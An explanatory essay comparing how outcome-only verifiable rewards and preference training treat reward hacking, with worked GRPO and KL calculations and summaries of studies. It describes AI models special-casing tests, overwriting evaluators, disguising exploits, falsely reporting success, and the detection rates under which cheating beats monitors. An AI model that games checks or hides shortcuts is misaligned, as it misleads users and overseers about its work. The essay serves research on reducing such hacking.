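# Why outcome-only verifiable rewards would favor exploits that preference training penalizes

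## Two ways of grading a model's work

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a large part of the internet. The grader can be a program that checks only the final result, for example by running tests on code the model has written. The scores can also come from human judgment of the response itself, usually through a second model that imitates the judges. Some researchers argue that the first kind of grading teaches models to cheat while the second often discourages it, but others dispute both claims.

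*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a book-length introduction to the field, describes the basic cycle. The model produces several answers to each of many questions, the training algorithm adjusts the model toward the good ones, and the process repeats with the same questions. A trajectory is everything the model does in one complete attempt, including its reasoning, tool calls, edits and final answer. It may be a page of working for a math problem or a long series of commands for a software task. In both cases, the grader usually returns a single number for the whole attempt.

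### Verifiers

A verifier is a program that computes a reward from the final result alone, regardless of the steps that led to it. Training on such outcome-only rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models that Lambert helped build. *Tulu 3* used the existing procedure for learning from human preferences but replaced the learned judge with a checking function. A response earned 10 points if it passed the check and 0 otherwise. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were math problems, for which the program extracts the final answer and compares it with a known solution. The other half were instructions with constraints that a program can check.

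For code, the usual verifier is a test suite. In Lambert's example, the model must write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the tests run it on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The reward is 1 if the outputs are 0, 1 and 55. (Some developers give partial credit for passing some of the tests.) A function that only stored those three answers would also earn the full reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states that a higher reward reflects progress on the intended task only when the verifier reliably judges correctness.

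*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes this in software engineering. The grader applies the model's patch to the code repository and runs the tests. This shows whether the patch passes, but not whether the model wrote it by ordinary debugging or, say, copied the original fix from the internet.

### Preference training

Many tasks have no reference answer. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* that rule-based verifiers need one, which confines them to math and code problems that are easy to check. No simple program can check whether an explanation of opportunity cost, another of Lambert's examples, is clear. Preference training handles such tasks by moving a model toward responses that people, or a model imitating them, rate above alternatives. Its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

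It starts with comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for this purpose. From the choices, developers fit a reward model, a model that gives any new response a numerical score. The Bradley-Terry formula links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

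Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, raters should prefer each response half the time. If A leads by one point, they should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the raters' choices. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A reward model therefore ranks responses but has no natural passing mark.

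The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high scorers likelier. The reward model is only an approximation of human judgment, and hard optimization against it tends to find responses that score better than they deserve. To limit this, developers add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model's starting behavior. Training then maximizes the average, over responses that the model itself produces, of

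reward − β × log(probability of the response now / its probability at the start)

The penalty is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of the logarithm, and β sets the penalty's strength. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimization. The Tülu team did most of its preference tuning this way.

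The Tülu team used the KL penalty in RLVR as well as in preference training, setting β at 0.05 for its final model with 8 billion parameters. By the formula, a response that had become ten times as likely as at the start would lose about 0.1 points, while a correct answer earned 10. The penalty depends only on the response's starting and current probabilities, so if an honest solution and a cheat were equally rare at the start, raising either one to the same probability would incur the same penalty.

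### Outcome and process feedback

A grader can also score a trajectory step by step, which researchers call process feedback. The process reward models that Lambert describes mark each step in a chain of reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect, so a solution that reaches the right number through a false step loses credit at that step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared this with outcome feedback on competition math. Each reward model picked the best of 500 candidate solutions, and the one trained on step-by-step feedback picked better at every amount of training data. The one trained on final-answer checks did worst, partly because those checks credit wrong reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. The paper notes that its math dataset may exaggerate this weakness. An earlier comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), instead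 suggests that a right answer is probably better evidence of a sound method in math than in other domains. If so, checking only outcomes should cause more problems outside math.

Preference training is hard to place in this scheme. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) classes learning from human preferences as outcome supervision because the rater usually gives one judgment on a whole response. But a person comparing two programs can read the code and see how each one gets its answers, while a test suite checks only the answers. For the argument about cheating, what the grader inspects matters more than how often it gives a grade. Raters don't inspect everything either. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, point out that RLHF mostly judges a model's final output, not the reasoning behind it.

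### Four attempts at one task

An exploit is a way of scoring well that the task's designers did not intend. Researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming. A hypothetical coding task shows how the two kinds of grader would treat an exploit.

A repository contains a function that should count the working days, Monday to Friday, between two dates. It miscounts whenever the range starts or ends on a weekend. A suite of six tests accompanies the task, each with a pair of dates and the right count, and the model can open the test file. Suppose that it makes four attempts:

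- A correct fix. The model repairs the weekend logic, and the function now works for any pair of dates.
- An honest failure. The model repairs the case where the range starts on a weekend but not the case where it ends on one. Its closing message reports that two tests still fail.
- A visible special-casing. The model adds six lines to the function, one for each test. Each line compares the input with that test's dates and returns the count that the test expects.
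- A disguised exploit. The new code takes five-sevenths of the calendar days and adds a "weekend correction". The model tuned the correction until all six tests passed, and a comment in the code presents it as the standard formula. On many other dates the count is wrong.

The table assumes a verifier that runs the six tests and gives a reward of 1 if all pass. It also assumes a rater who reads the finished code and closing message but does not try other dates or see the rest of the trajectory.

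| Attempt | Counts on other dates | Verifier | Code-reading rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix | right | 1 | high |
| Honest failure | sometimes wrong | 0 | middling |
| Visible special-casing | as faulty as before | 1 | lowest |
| Disguised exploit | often wrong | 1 | high, if the disguise holds |

The verifier gives the correct fix and the two exploits the same reward, and only the honest failure earns nothing. A rater can rank the special-casing below the honest failure, and a reward model fitted to such choices would learn to do the same. That ranking is a guess about what a competent programmer would prefer; a hurried rater who checked only whether the tests passed would grade more like the verifier.

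Whether an exploit is visible or hidden depends on what the grader can see. The special-casing is visible to this rater because the six lines are in the code. The tuned correction is hidden from the same rater, but it would be visible to somebody who had watched the model adjust the constants. The verifier's column also depends on the set-up. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives coding agents a series of tasks that build on their own earlier code. For its optimization tasks, the verifiers generate new inputs at grading time, so that a function cannot pass by returning stored outputs. The special-casing would almost certainly earn 0 on six new pairs of dates, and the tuned correction probably would too.

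Real models make attempts like this. The Qwen Team ran an automated review of attempts by one of its models at software tasks from the training data. The review flagged 30% of the attempts for suspected overfitting to visible tests, and 52% of those flagged passed, compared with 60% of all attempts.

The thesis is that outcome-only rewards reinforce any trajectory that passes, including exploits, while preference training often penalizes the exploits its graders can see. One objection is that models also learn to game preference graders by producing responses that look better than they are. Another is that chat training, the demonstrations and preference training that shape a model's conversational behavior, may teach a model to hide its shortcuts without giving them up.

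### Exploits in training and exploits in use

The thesis is about training, but much of the evidence comes from finished models. A LessWrong post, *confusion around the term reward hacking*, separates two meanings of the term. In the first, training rewards behavior that the developers did not want, and the model learns it. In the second, a model cheats on a task it has been given, for instance by special-casing a user's tests, whether or not any training reward depends on the result.

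Exploiting the training reward and cheating on a stated task often coincide, but each can occur alone. A preference grader may reinforce flattery, which exploits the training reward without cheating on a stated task. Conversely, the post reports that training on documents about reward hacking can induce cheating on tasks. It also mentions speculation that well-designed rewards teach general persistence, which then turns into cheating when a task is too hard. METR, which tests frontier AI systems, treats cheating on its own evaluations as evidence that a model learned to cheat in training. The post calls this a plausible cause, but not the only one.

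*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) studies the behavior of finished models. It defines an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. In the paper's coding task, one of the unit tests expects a wrong output, so only an incorrect program can pass every test. The default version also gives the model an explicit way to fail honestly, a command to quit without submitting code. A model that games this task has shown a propensity to exploit, but tracing that propensity to a particular reward requires further evidence of how the model behaved before and after that reward was introduced.

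Such tracing is hard because current models usually receive both kinds of training. The Tülu models had preference tuning and then RLVR. DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight model that popularized RLVR, had a long stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and then a final stage that combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models. Lambert describes more recent recipes in which developers train several specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train a single model to reproduce all their skills. All the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used to test the effect of reasoning training had RLVR on math and code, and some also had reinforcement learning from reward models on a broader set of tasks.

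Developers can even combine both signals in one score. The Tülu team tried adding a reward model's score to the verifier's and found that this mostly introduced noise. Tarek and Beheshti kept a binary reward for correct answers to medical questions and subtracted penalties for skipping the reasoning or putting it in the wrong place. The distinction between verifiers and preference graders therefore applies to reward signals and only loosely to products. A "reasoning model" that cheats more than a "chat model" may differ from it in size, skill and training data as well as in how it was graded.

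## The case that outcome-only rewards reinforce any passing attempt

The argument that RLVR teaches cheating starts from the fact that the training maximizes the probability that an attempt passes the verifier. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) writes this as the sum of the probabilities of all accepted responses and notes that the training signal does not depend on how the model divides its probability among them. By this measure, a given increase in pass rate is the same improvement whether the model achieves it by special-casing tests or by fixing bugs.

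### Credit for the whole trajectory

Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces trajectory y on some task, and let R(y) be 1 if y passes and 0 if it fails. The average reward is a sum over all possible trajectories:

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, the gradient ∇J. The verifier is a fixed program, so R(y) stays the same when the parameters change, and only the probabilities move:

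∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y)

Nobody can list every trajectory, but the model can produce samples. Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), the sum is also an average over the model's own attempts:

∇J = average of R(y) ∇log π(y)

A model writes a trajectory one token, or short piece of text, at a time. The probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

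∇J = average of R(y) × [∇log p(token 1) + ∇log p(token 2) + … + ∇log p(last token)]

Tool outputs come from outside the model, so they add no terms. The single number R(y) multiplies the whole bracket, so every token of a passing trajectory gets the same credit. The formula has no term for how the model reached the end state.

In the working-days task, the model might read the function, try a genuine repair that leaves two tests failing, then open the test file and add six lines that return the expected counts. The attempt passes, so the update makes all of these steps more likely, including the failed repair. Over many attempts, these errors in credit partly average out, and steps that occur more often in passing attempts than in failing ones become more likely on balance. This can reinforce careful debugging, but it can also reinforce copying expected outputs from the test file if attempts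 that do so pass more often.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) points out that if all sampled responses pass and carry equal weight, this update is the same as supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce chosen examples. Training on a passing exploit therefore affects the model much as training on a demonstration of cheating would.

### A group of eight attempts

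Most current training compares attempts with each other. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek-R1 made popular. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives an advantage, which takes the place of R(y) in the update. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the formula, here without a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

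advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard task. Seven are honest and fail, and one is an exploit that passes. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The exploit's advantage is 0.875 / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each honest attempt's advantage is −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38.

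The update raises the probability of the exploit and lowers that of all seven honest attempts. One of the seven may end with a candid report that two tests still fail, and another with a false claim that everything works. Both get an advantage of −0.38, so training doesn't favor the candid ending. An honest failure report has a negative advantage in every group where another attempt passes, because its score is then below the group's mean. If the other seven all pass, the report gets −2.65.

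If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. This is true even if all eight are exploits, so training does not correct a model that always cheats successfully on a task. A group of eight failures also provides no signal, so on a very hard task, a single successful exploit can create a strong one. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) observes that with eight samples, training can distinguish only the success counts from 0/8 to 8/8. A group whose only passes are two correct fixes therefore gets the same count, 2/8, as a group whose only passes are two exploits.

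Variants of the algorithm change the sizes of these advantages but not their signs. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages here would be +0.875 and −0.125. It also does not average over the length of each response. With that averaging, training reinforces each token of a short exploit more strongly than each token of a long correct solution with the same advantage.

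### When an exploit gains on honest work

In that example the only passing attempt was a cheat, but a correct fix in its place would have earned the same +2.65. The verifier rewards honest and cheating passes equally, so exploits gain on honest work only where they pass more often. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that the objective doesn't determine whether the share of passes that are exploits goes up, goes down or stays the same as the overall pass rate rises.

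An exploit's advantage over the average attempt depends heavily on how hard the task is. Suppose, for illustration, that a model tries an exploit in 2% of its attempts, and that exploits pass 95% of the time while honest attempts pass 10% of the time. The overall pass rate is then 11.7%, which is 83 percentage points below the rate for exploits and about 2 points above the rate for honest attempts. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the overall rate would be 90.1%, only 5 points below the rate for exploits.

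When the KL penalty has weight β, the distribution that maximizes reward minus penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.1, a pass multiplies a response's weight by e^10, about 22,000, and a failure leaves it unchanged. The result depends on how finely the model can distinguish between its options.

At one extreme, the model can learn which individual honest attempts pass. Training then multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by the same factor, and failures nearly disappear. At the start, passing exploits made up 1.9% of attempts (95% of 2%) and honest passes 9.8% (10% of 98%), so exploits end up as about 16% of the total (1.9 / 11.7). Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe RLVR as a filter that, at the optimum, raises the probability of accepted responses as a group but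 keeps the starting model's mix within the group.

At the other extreme, the model can only choose between strategies. It cannot predict which honest attempts will pass, so each strategy's weight depends on its average reward. The exploit's weight is 0.02 × e^9.5, or about 267, and the weight of honest work is 0.98 × e^1, or about 2.7. Exploits therefore get about 99% of the total weight.

| Honest pass rate | Exploit share if the model can learn which honest attempts pass | Exploit share if it can only choose between strategies |
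|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 16% | about 99% |
| 90% | about 2% | about 3% |

These figures are not measurements. Real training presumably falls between the columns, because models get better at debugging but cannot predict with certainty which attempt will work on a new task. The pressure toward the exploit also weakens as honest work improves.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule behind the last column. A rare behavior overtakes a common one when its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the initial odds against it. Here the odds are 49 to 1 and their logarithm is about 3.9, so the exploit's pass rate must exceed that of honest work by about 39 percentage points. Li and Liu note that crossing such a threshold can make behavior appear to change suddenly.

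The 3% for easy tasks therefore depends on a fairly strong penalty. The Tülu team used a β of 0.05 with 10 points for a pass, which is equivalent to a β of 0.005 in this example. The exploit would then need a pass rate only about 2 percentage points higher than honest work's, so it would take over even on tasks where honest work passes 90% of the time. A weaker penalty would not change the 16%, because the filter preserves the mix of passing attempts. According to Li and colleagues, practical training often uses little or no KL penalty.

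### What the argument requires

An exploit has to appear in the model's own attempts before training can reinforce it. An exploit that the model tries 2% of the time will appear in about 15% of groups of eight attempts, and one that it tries once in 10,000 attempts will appear in about one group in 1,250. Even at the lower rate, a single pass over 30,000 prompts, roughly the number the Tülu team used, would contain about 24 such attempts. On hard tasks, most of them would be the only passing attempt in their group.

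The verifier also has to accept the exploit, and some researchers doubt that this happens much. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal that presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker, but they disagree with it. A proof checker certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may not capture the intended problem. Tests also accept some incorrect programs.

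Acceptance errors do the most damage when the model can learn to cause them. If a verifier accepts wrong answers at random, no kind of wrong answer earns more than another, and Gupta and Joshi find that such errors mostly slow learning. In one set of arithmetic experiments they summarize, the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained a trigger, such as a certain word. The loss of accuracy tracked the product of how often the model used the trigger before training and how much reward the trigger added. These two quantities correspond to the 2% and the difference in pass rates in the calculation above. Models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

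Finally, honest success has to be rare compared with success through the exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models could overwrite the program that evaluated them. The models' early attempts failed and they went back to ordinary solutions, but they later tried hacking again and succeeded, most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. If the argument is right, cheating should be most common on tasks at or beyond the limit of a model's ability. Developers have a reason to keep training on such tasks, because tasks that the model always solves produce no learning signal.

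### How far the starting model decides what grows

The calculation took the 2% as given. If reinforcement learning mainly reweights what a model already does, that starting rate matters a great deal, as does the earlier training that produced it. Li and Liu propose the term "accessible support" for the behaviors that a model can practically produce within a limited budget of attempts. Some of these behaviors are routine, while others are rare enough that they usually take hundreds of attempts to appear. Reinforcement can make a rare behavior common, so an exploit that training seems to have created may already have been present, unnoticed, in the base model.

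Reinforcement learning may expand what a model can do when it uses tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, using a reward for matching the correct answer exactly. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 at least once in 64 attempts and the base model solved 77, with five problems gained and one lost. On math problems without the tool, both solved 84. The differences are small, and the base model might eventually solve a problem it failed 64 times. Still, Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to the trained model favoring those of the base model's existing strategies whose later reasoning more often led to a right answer. A coding agent might similarly combine familiar steps (listing files,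 reading the tests, editing the configuration) into an exploit that the base model would almost never complete.

Experiments with meaningless rewards give evidence that the starting model matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open math model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 points, rewarding matches to a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1, and assigning rewards by coin flip raised it by 21.4.

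Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code in its reasoning more often. Before training, 65% of its answers already contained such code, which it never ran, and these answers were right more often than the others. After training with any of the spurious rewards, the share was around 90% or more. When Shao and colleagues rewarded every response that contained the word "python", it passed 99% within 20 training steps. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2-7B wrote no code before training, and spurious rewards rarely helped them.

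A coin-flip reward should have no effect on average, since every response is equally likely to score above the group's mean. Shao and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain from random rewards to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. They argue that this limit favors tokens that are already likely. When they removed clipping, runs gained or lost accuracy by chance.

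Others dispute this. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen MATH-500 during its initial training and that random rewards help it retrieve the answers. Random rewards did not meaningfully improve its performance on newly generated ten-step arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorization in a later Qwen model but not in Llama or OLMo. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that in another team's experiments, random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes hurt performance.

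Memorization cannot be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random rewards on synthetic problems. The paper compared two checkpoints of an OLMo model, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun to add more task-focused data. Both were trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. In another comparison, two checkpoints that both began at 3.5% accuracy were trained with rewards for correct answers. One reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

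If exploits behave like math skills in this respect, a low rate of cheating before training is a poor guide to how quickly cheating will grow. The spurious-reward results also indicate that a behavior can become more frequent during RLVR without earning more reward than the alternatives, so growth alone doesn't show that the verifier rewarded it more. Showing that requires a comparison with training in which the behavior earns no extra reward.

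### When accepted errors crowd out correct answers

The filter result describes an optimum that ordinary training may never reach. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyzes the path instead, under the simplifying assumptions that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and that training follows the exact gradient. The paper divides responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors or hacks (H), and rejected ones (N). For each group, a vector s gives the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. If q is the share of hacks among accepted responses, that share grows exactly when

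(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, leakage, is positive when changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct responses. Learning to read test files closely could be such a change if it helps a model special-case the tests more than it helps with honest repairs. The second term, which the paper calls hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, so the more there are, the more strongly training pushes toward them. The share of hacks falls when leakage is negative and large enough to outweigh hack bias.

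In simulations where hacks made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, verifier reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, while reward kept rising. At 50%, correctness fell throughout.

The paper also tests a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task where it must replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt contains a hint that gets those two right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint passes. The researchers first trained the model on examples that were 30% correct, 30% hacks and 40% rejected, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final responses, but only 2.2% were correct. If training had only filtered out the rejected responses, about half of the rest would have been correct. The model had already learned the hack from many examples,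 so the result shows how an exploit can displace correct answers once it is common, but not how a model would find one.

The verifier's records don't show which accepted answers are correct. If two cases differ only in which accepted answers are correct, training produces the same rewards and updates in both. The paper proves that no monitor can distinguish the two cases from those records alone, and that no adjustment based on them is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers. The proof assumes that nobody inspects the responses. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted responses for correctness and used the labels to correct the updates, final correctness reached 95.2%.

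### Exploits that work on many tasks

Li and colleagues identify two further reasons why training departs from the filter. One applies within a single task. When two responses earn the same reward, gradient steps favor the one that is already more likely. An exploit that takes the same form every time could therefore gain probability relative to correct solutions that are more common in total but spread across many rare forms.

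The other reason is that all tasks share the same parameters, so an update on one task changes the model's behavior on others. If a task accepts a particular wrong answer, training on that task makes the answer more likely on every task, while training on a task that rejects it makes it less likely. Each task's effect is stronger the more often the model gives that answer on it.

To isolate this effect, Li and colleagues trained a tiny model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplications. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer per problem. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of verifier errors constant. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training reduced this figure to 2.5%. When one wrong answer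 worked on all 64, the figure averaged 16% after training, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, so this is not clear evidence of an increase. With GRPO in groups of eight, the figure clearly increased, by 66 percentage points. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer affected the results.

A simplified version of their analysis predicts that a shared wrong answer spreads roughly while the fraction of tasks that accept it exceeds the model's overall pass rate. The same exploit can therefore spread early in training, when few attempts pass, and decline later as the pass rate rises. This is another reason to expect exploits to spread on hard tasks.

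It also affects which loopholes a developer should close first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. One removed a wrong answer that worked on every problem, and the other removed scattered errors that each worked on one. Accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second, and the gap grew to 38 points at a higher learning rate. A stronger KL penalty did not substitute for these repairs. When errors worked on one problem each, it cut accuracy from 98% to 82% because it held the model near its starting mix and kept training from suppressing the errors.

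In coding, stored answers to one task's tests are useless on the next task, but editing the test file to make everything pass may work on every task. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why some studies find that training amplifies cheating while others find that models merely keep their initial errors. They haven't tested the idea on full-size language models. In their toy setting, a shared exploit is always the same string, whereas a habit such as reading the tests and copying the expected outputs produces different code each time.

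## The case that raters and reward models punish cheating they can see

A rater who reads the code can grade it on more than whether it passes, so in the working-days example the rater can prefer the honest failure to the visible special-casing. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) points out that test results alone also give no basis for preferring a more efficient attempt or a better patch.

Expert reviewers often reject code that passes automated tests. METR (2026) asked maintainers of open-source projects to review patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automated tests. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions. They would have refused to merge about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The maintainers judged whether the patches were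 good enough, not whether the agents had cheated, so the study shows only that they apply standards that the tests leave out.

### From a comparison to a penalty

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer the honest failure to the visible special-casing. The Bradley-Terry formula reproduces these choices when the honest failure's score is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, higher. Fitting approaches this gap one comparison at a time. Each choice pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to

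1 − P(winner preferred to loser)

where P is the reward model's current estimate. If the two scores start out equal, the push is 0.5. At a gap of 1.39, a rater who prefers the honest failure adds a push of only 0.2, and a rater who prefers the exploit pushes back with 0.8. There are four of the first kind for each of the second, so the pushes cancel and the gap stays where it is.

In the earlier group of eight attempts, the exploit was the only one to pass and had an advantage of +2.65. Suppose a reward model scores the same group and gives the seven honest attempts equal scores and the exploit a lower one. The exploit's advantage then reverses to −2.65, and each honest attempt gets +0.38. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't matter here because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In practice the seven honest scores would differ, which would usually make the exploit's disadvantage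 smaller.

A reward model also has to score exploits that no rater has compared. The eight reward models that Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested in *HARVE* compute the score in a final step as w · h, where h is a list of numbers that describes the response and w is a list of weights. When a rater prefers an honest failure to an exploit, fitting moves w in the direction h_honest − h_exploit. The score of a new response then changes in proportion to

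(h_honest − h_exploit) · h_new

The new response's score falls if the response overlaps more with the exploit than with the honest failure. For example, one of the numbers in h might track whether code compares its input with the exact values in a test. Labels on date functions would then also lower the score of a special-cased tax calculator. An edited test file might not share that feature, so the same labels could leave its score unchanged. The formula is simplified, because fitting normally changes h as well as w.

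### When an exploit still pays

Graders miss some exploits, so a penalty discourages cheating only if it applies often enough. Let a pass be worth 1, and let exploits pass with probability p_e and honest attempts with probability p_h. The grader recognizes an exploit with probability d and then deducts c. On average an exploit earns p_e − d × c and an honest attempt earns p_h, so the exploit pays when

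d < (p_e − p_h) / c

In the earlier example, exploits pass 95% of the time and honest work passes 10% of the time. With a penalty of 2, cheating earns more reward on average than honest work unless the grader recognizes at least 42.5% of exploits (0.85 / 2). If honest work passes 90% of the time, that threshold falls to 2.5%. The pass rates are invented and the penalty is arbitrary, but the example shows that the same grader can deter cheating on easy tasks and fail to deter it on hard ones.

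Some developers cancel the reward instead of deducting a penalty. In the training that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, a model-based judge examined submissions that had passed the tests, and those it classified as successful hacks received zero. An exploit then earns p_e × (1 − d), so it pays when d is below 1 − p_h / p_e. This rule requires much better detection on hard tasks:

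| Treatment of a recognized exploit | Detection needed if honest work passes 10% of the time | Detection needed if it passes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct 2 points | 42.5% | 2.5% |
| Cancel the reward | 89.5% | 5.3% |

Under the second rule, a recognized exploit earns the same reward as an honest failure. If honest work never passes, the exploit has a higher expected reward than honest work unless detection is perfect. A preference grader can avoid this by ranking the recognized exploit below the honest failure.

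Graders sometimes penalize honest work too. If they do so with probability f, honest attempts earn p_h − f × c, and the detection threshold rises to (p_e − p_h) / c + f. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the 42.5% in the table would become 62.5%. A grader that flags every attempt doesn't deter exploits, because it penalizes honest attempts just as often.

An experiment by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, allows a check on this reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems that paid 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The model could collect all 3.5 points by redefining the function that ran the tests. The researchers simulated a monitor with 90% accuracy by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. They calculate that hacking then earned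 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, given that honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. A 3-point penalty reproduces both figures:

hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest work: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

With 3 points as the unit, the threshold is 0.65 + 0.1 = 0.75, which is below the monitor's detection rate of 0.9. Wong and colleagues report that the trained models' performance under simulated monitors was in line with the expected value of hacking.

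Wong and colleagues also varied the penalty in runs with real monitors. Penalties worth half as much as a pass did not reduce hacking. The inequality predicts this, because deterring the hack would require a detection rate of (1 − 0.35) / 0.5 = 1.3, and no detection rate can exceed 1. Monitors set to flag few responses also failed. They report that the model in these runs learned the hack despite light, infrequent penalties, without first needing to evade the monitor. The inequality treats the detection rate d as fixed, although training can also shift a model toward exploits that the grader misses.

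### How often graders recognize cheating in code

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests whether model judges can find exploits in 517 coding conversations, which average 26 messages. Of these, 268 contain at least one of 54 kinds of exploit, such as deleted tests, stored outputs or solutions copied from the web. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the candidate conversations, and three software engineers reviewed them and rejected about a fifth.

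The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one trajectory at a time and 63% when it compared several. These are macro F1 scores, not the share of exploits caught. They average a score for finding exploits and a score for recognizing honest work, both of which fall with misses and false alarms. A coin flip would score about 50%, since the set is split about evenly between exploits and honest work. Claude Opus 4.5 made no false accusations when it saw one trajectory at a time but missed a large share of the exploits.

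The gain from comparison somewhat supports the thesis, because preference raters also compare responses. But the judges were better at identifying the type of exploit when 90% of the trajectories in a group were honest than when 25% were. If the same holds in training, a judge would work best while an exploit is rare and get worse as the exploit spreads.

When judges detected a mechanical exploit, such as an edited test or a special-cased input, they usually described it correctly, but they did much worse with exploits that depend on the purpose of the task, such as misusing a tool to obtain the answer. People did well on both kinds, according to Deshpande and colleagues, but it took them time. The engineers' average difficulty rating was 2.5 on a scale where 2 means a few minutes of review and 3 means about 15 minutes. A rater who spends less time on each comparison would probably miss some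 of these exploits.

When the judges made mistakes, they often cleared an exploit because the user in the conversation had accepted the result or because the agent had been open about its shortcut. In other cases they treated an exploit as merely poor engineering. All of these conversations are synthetic, and the model that wrote them was told to make the exploits subtle, so judges might find ordinary cheating easier to detect.

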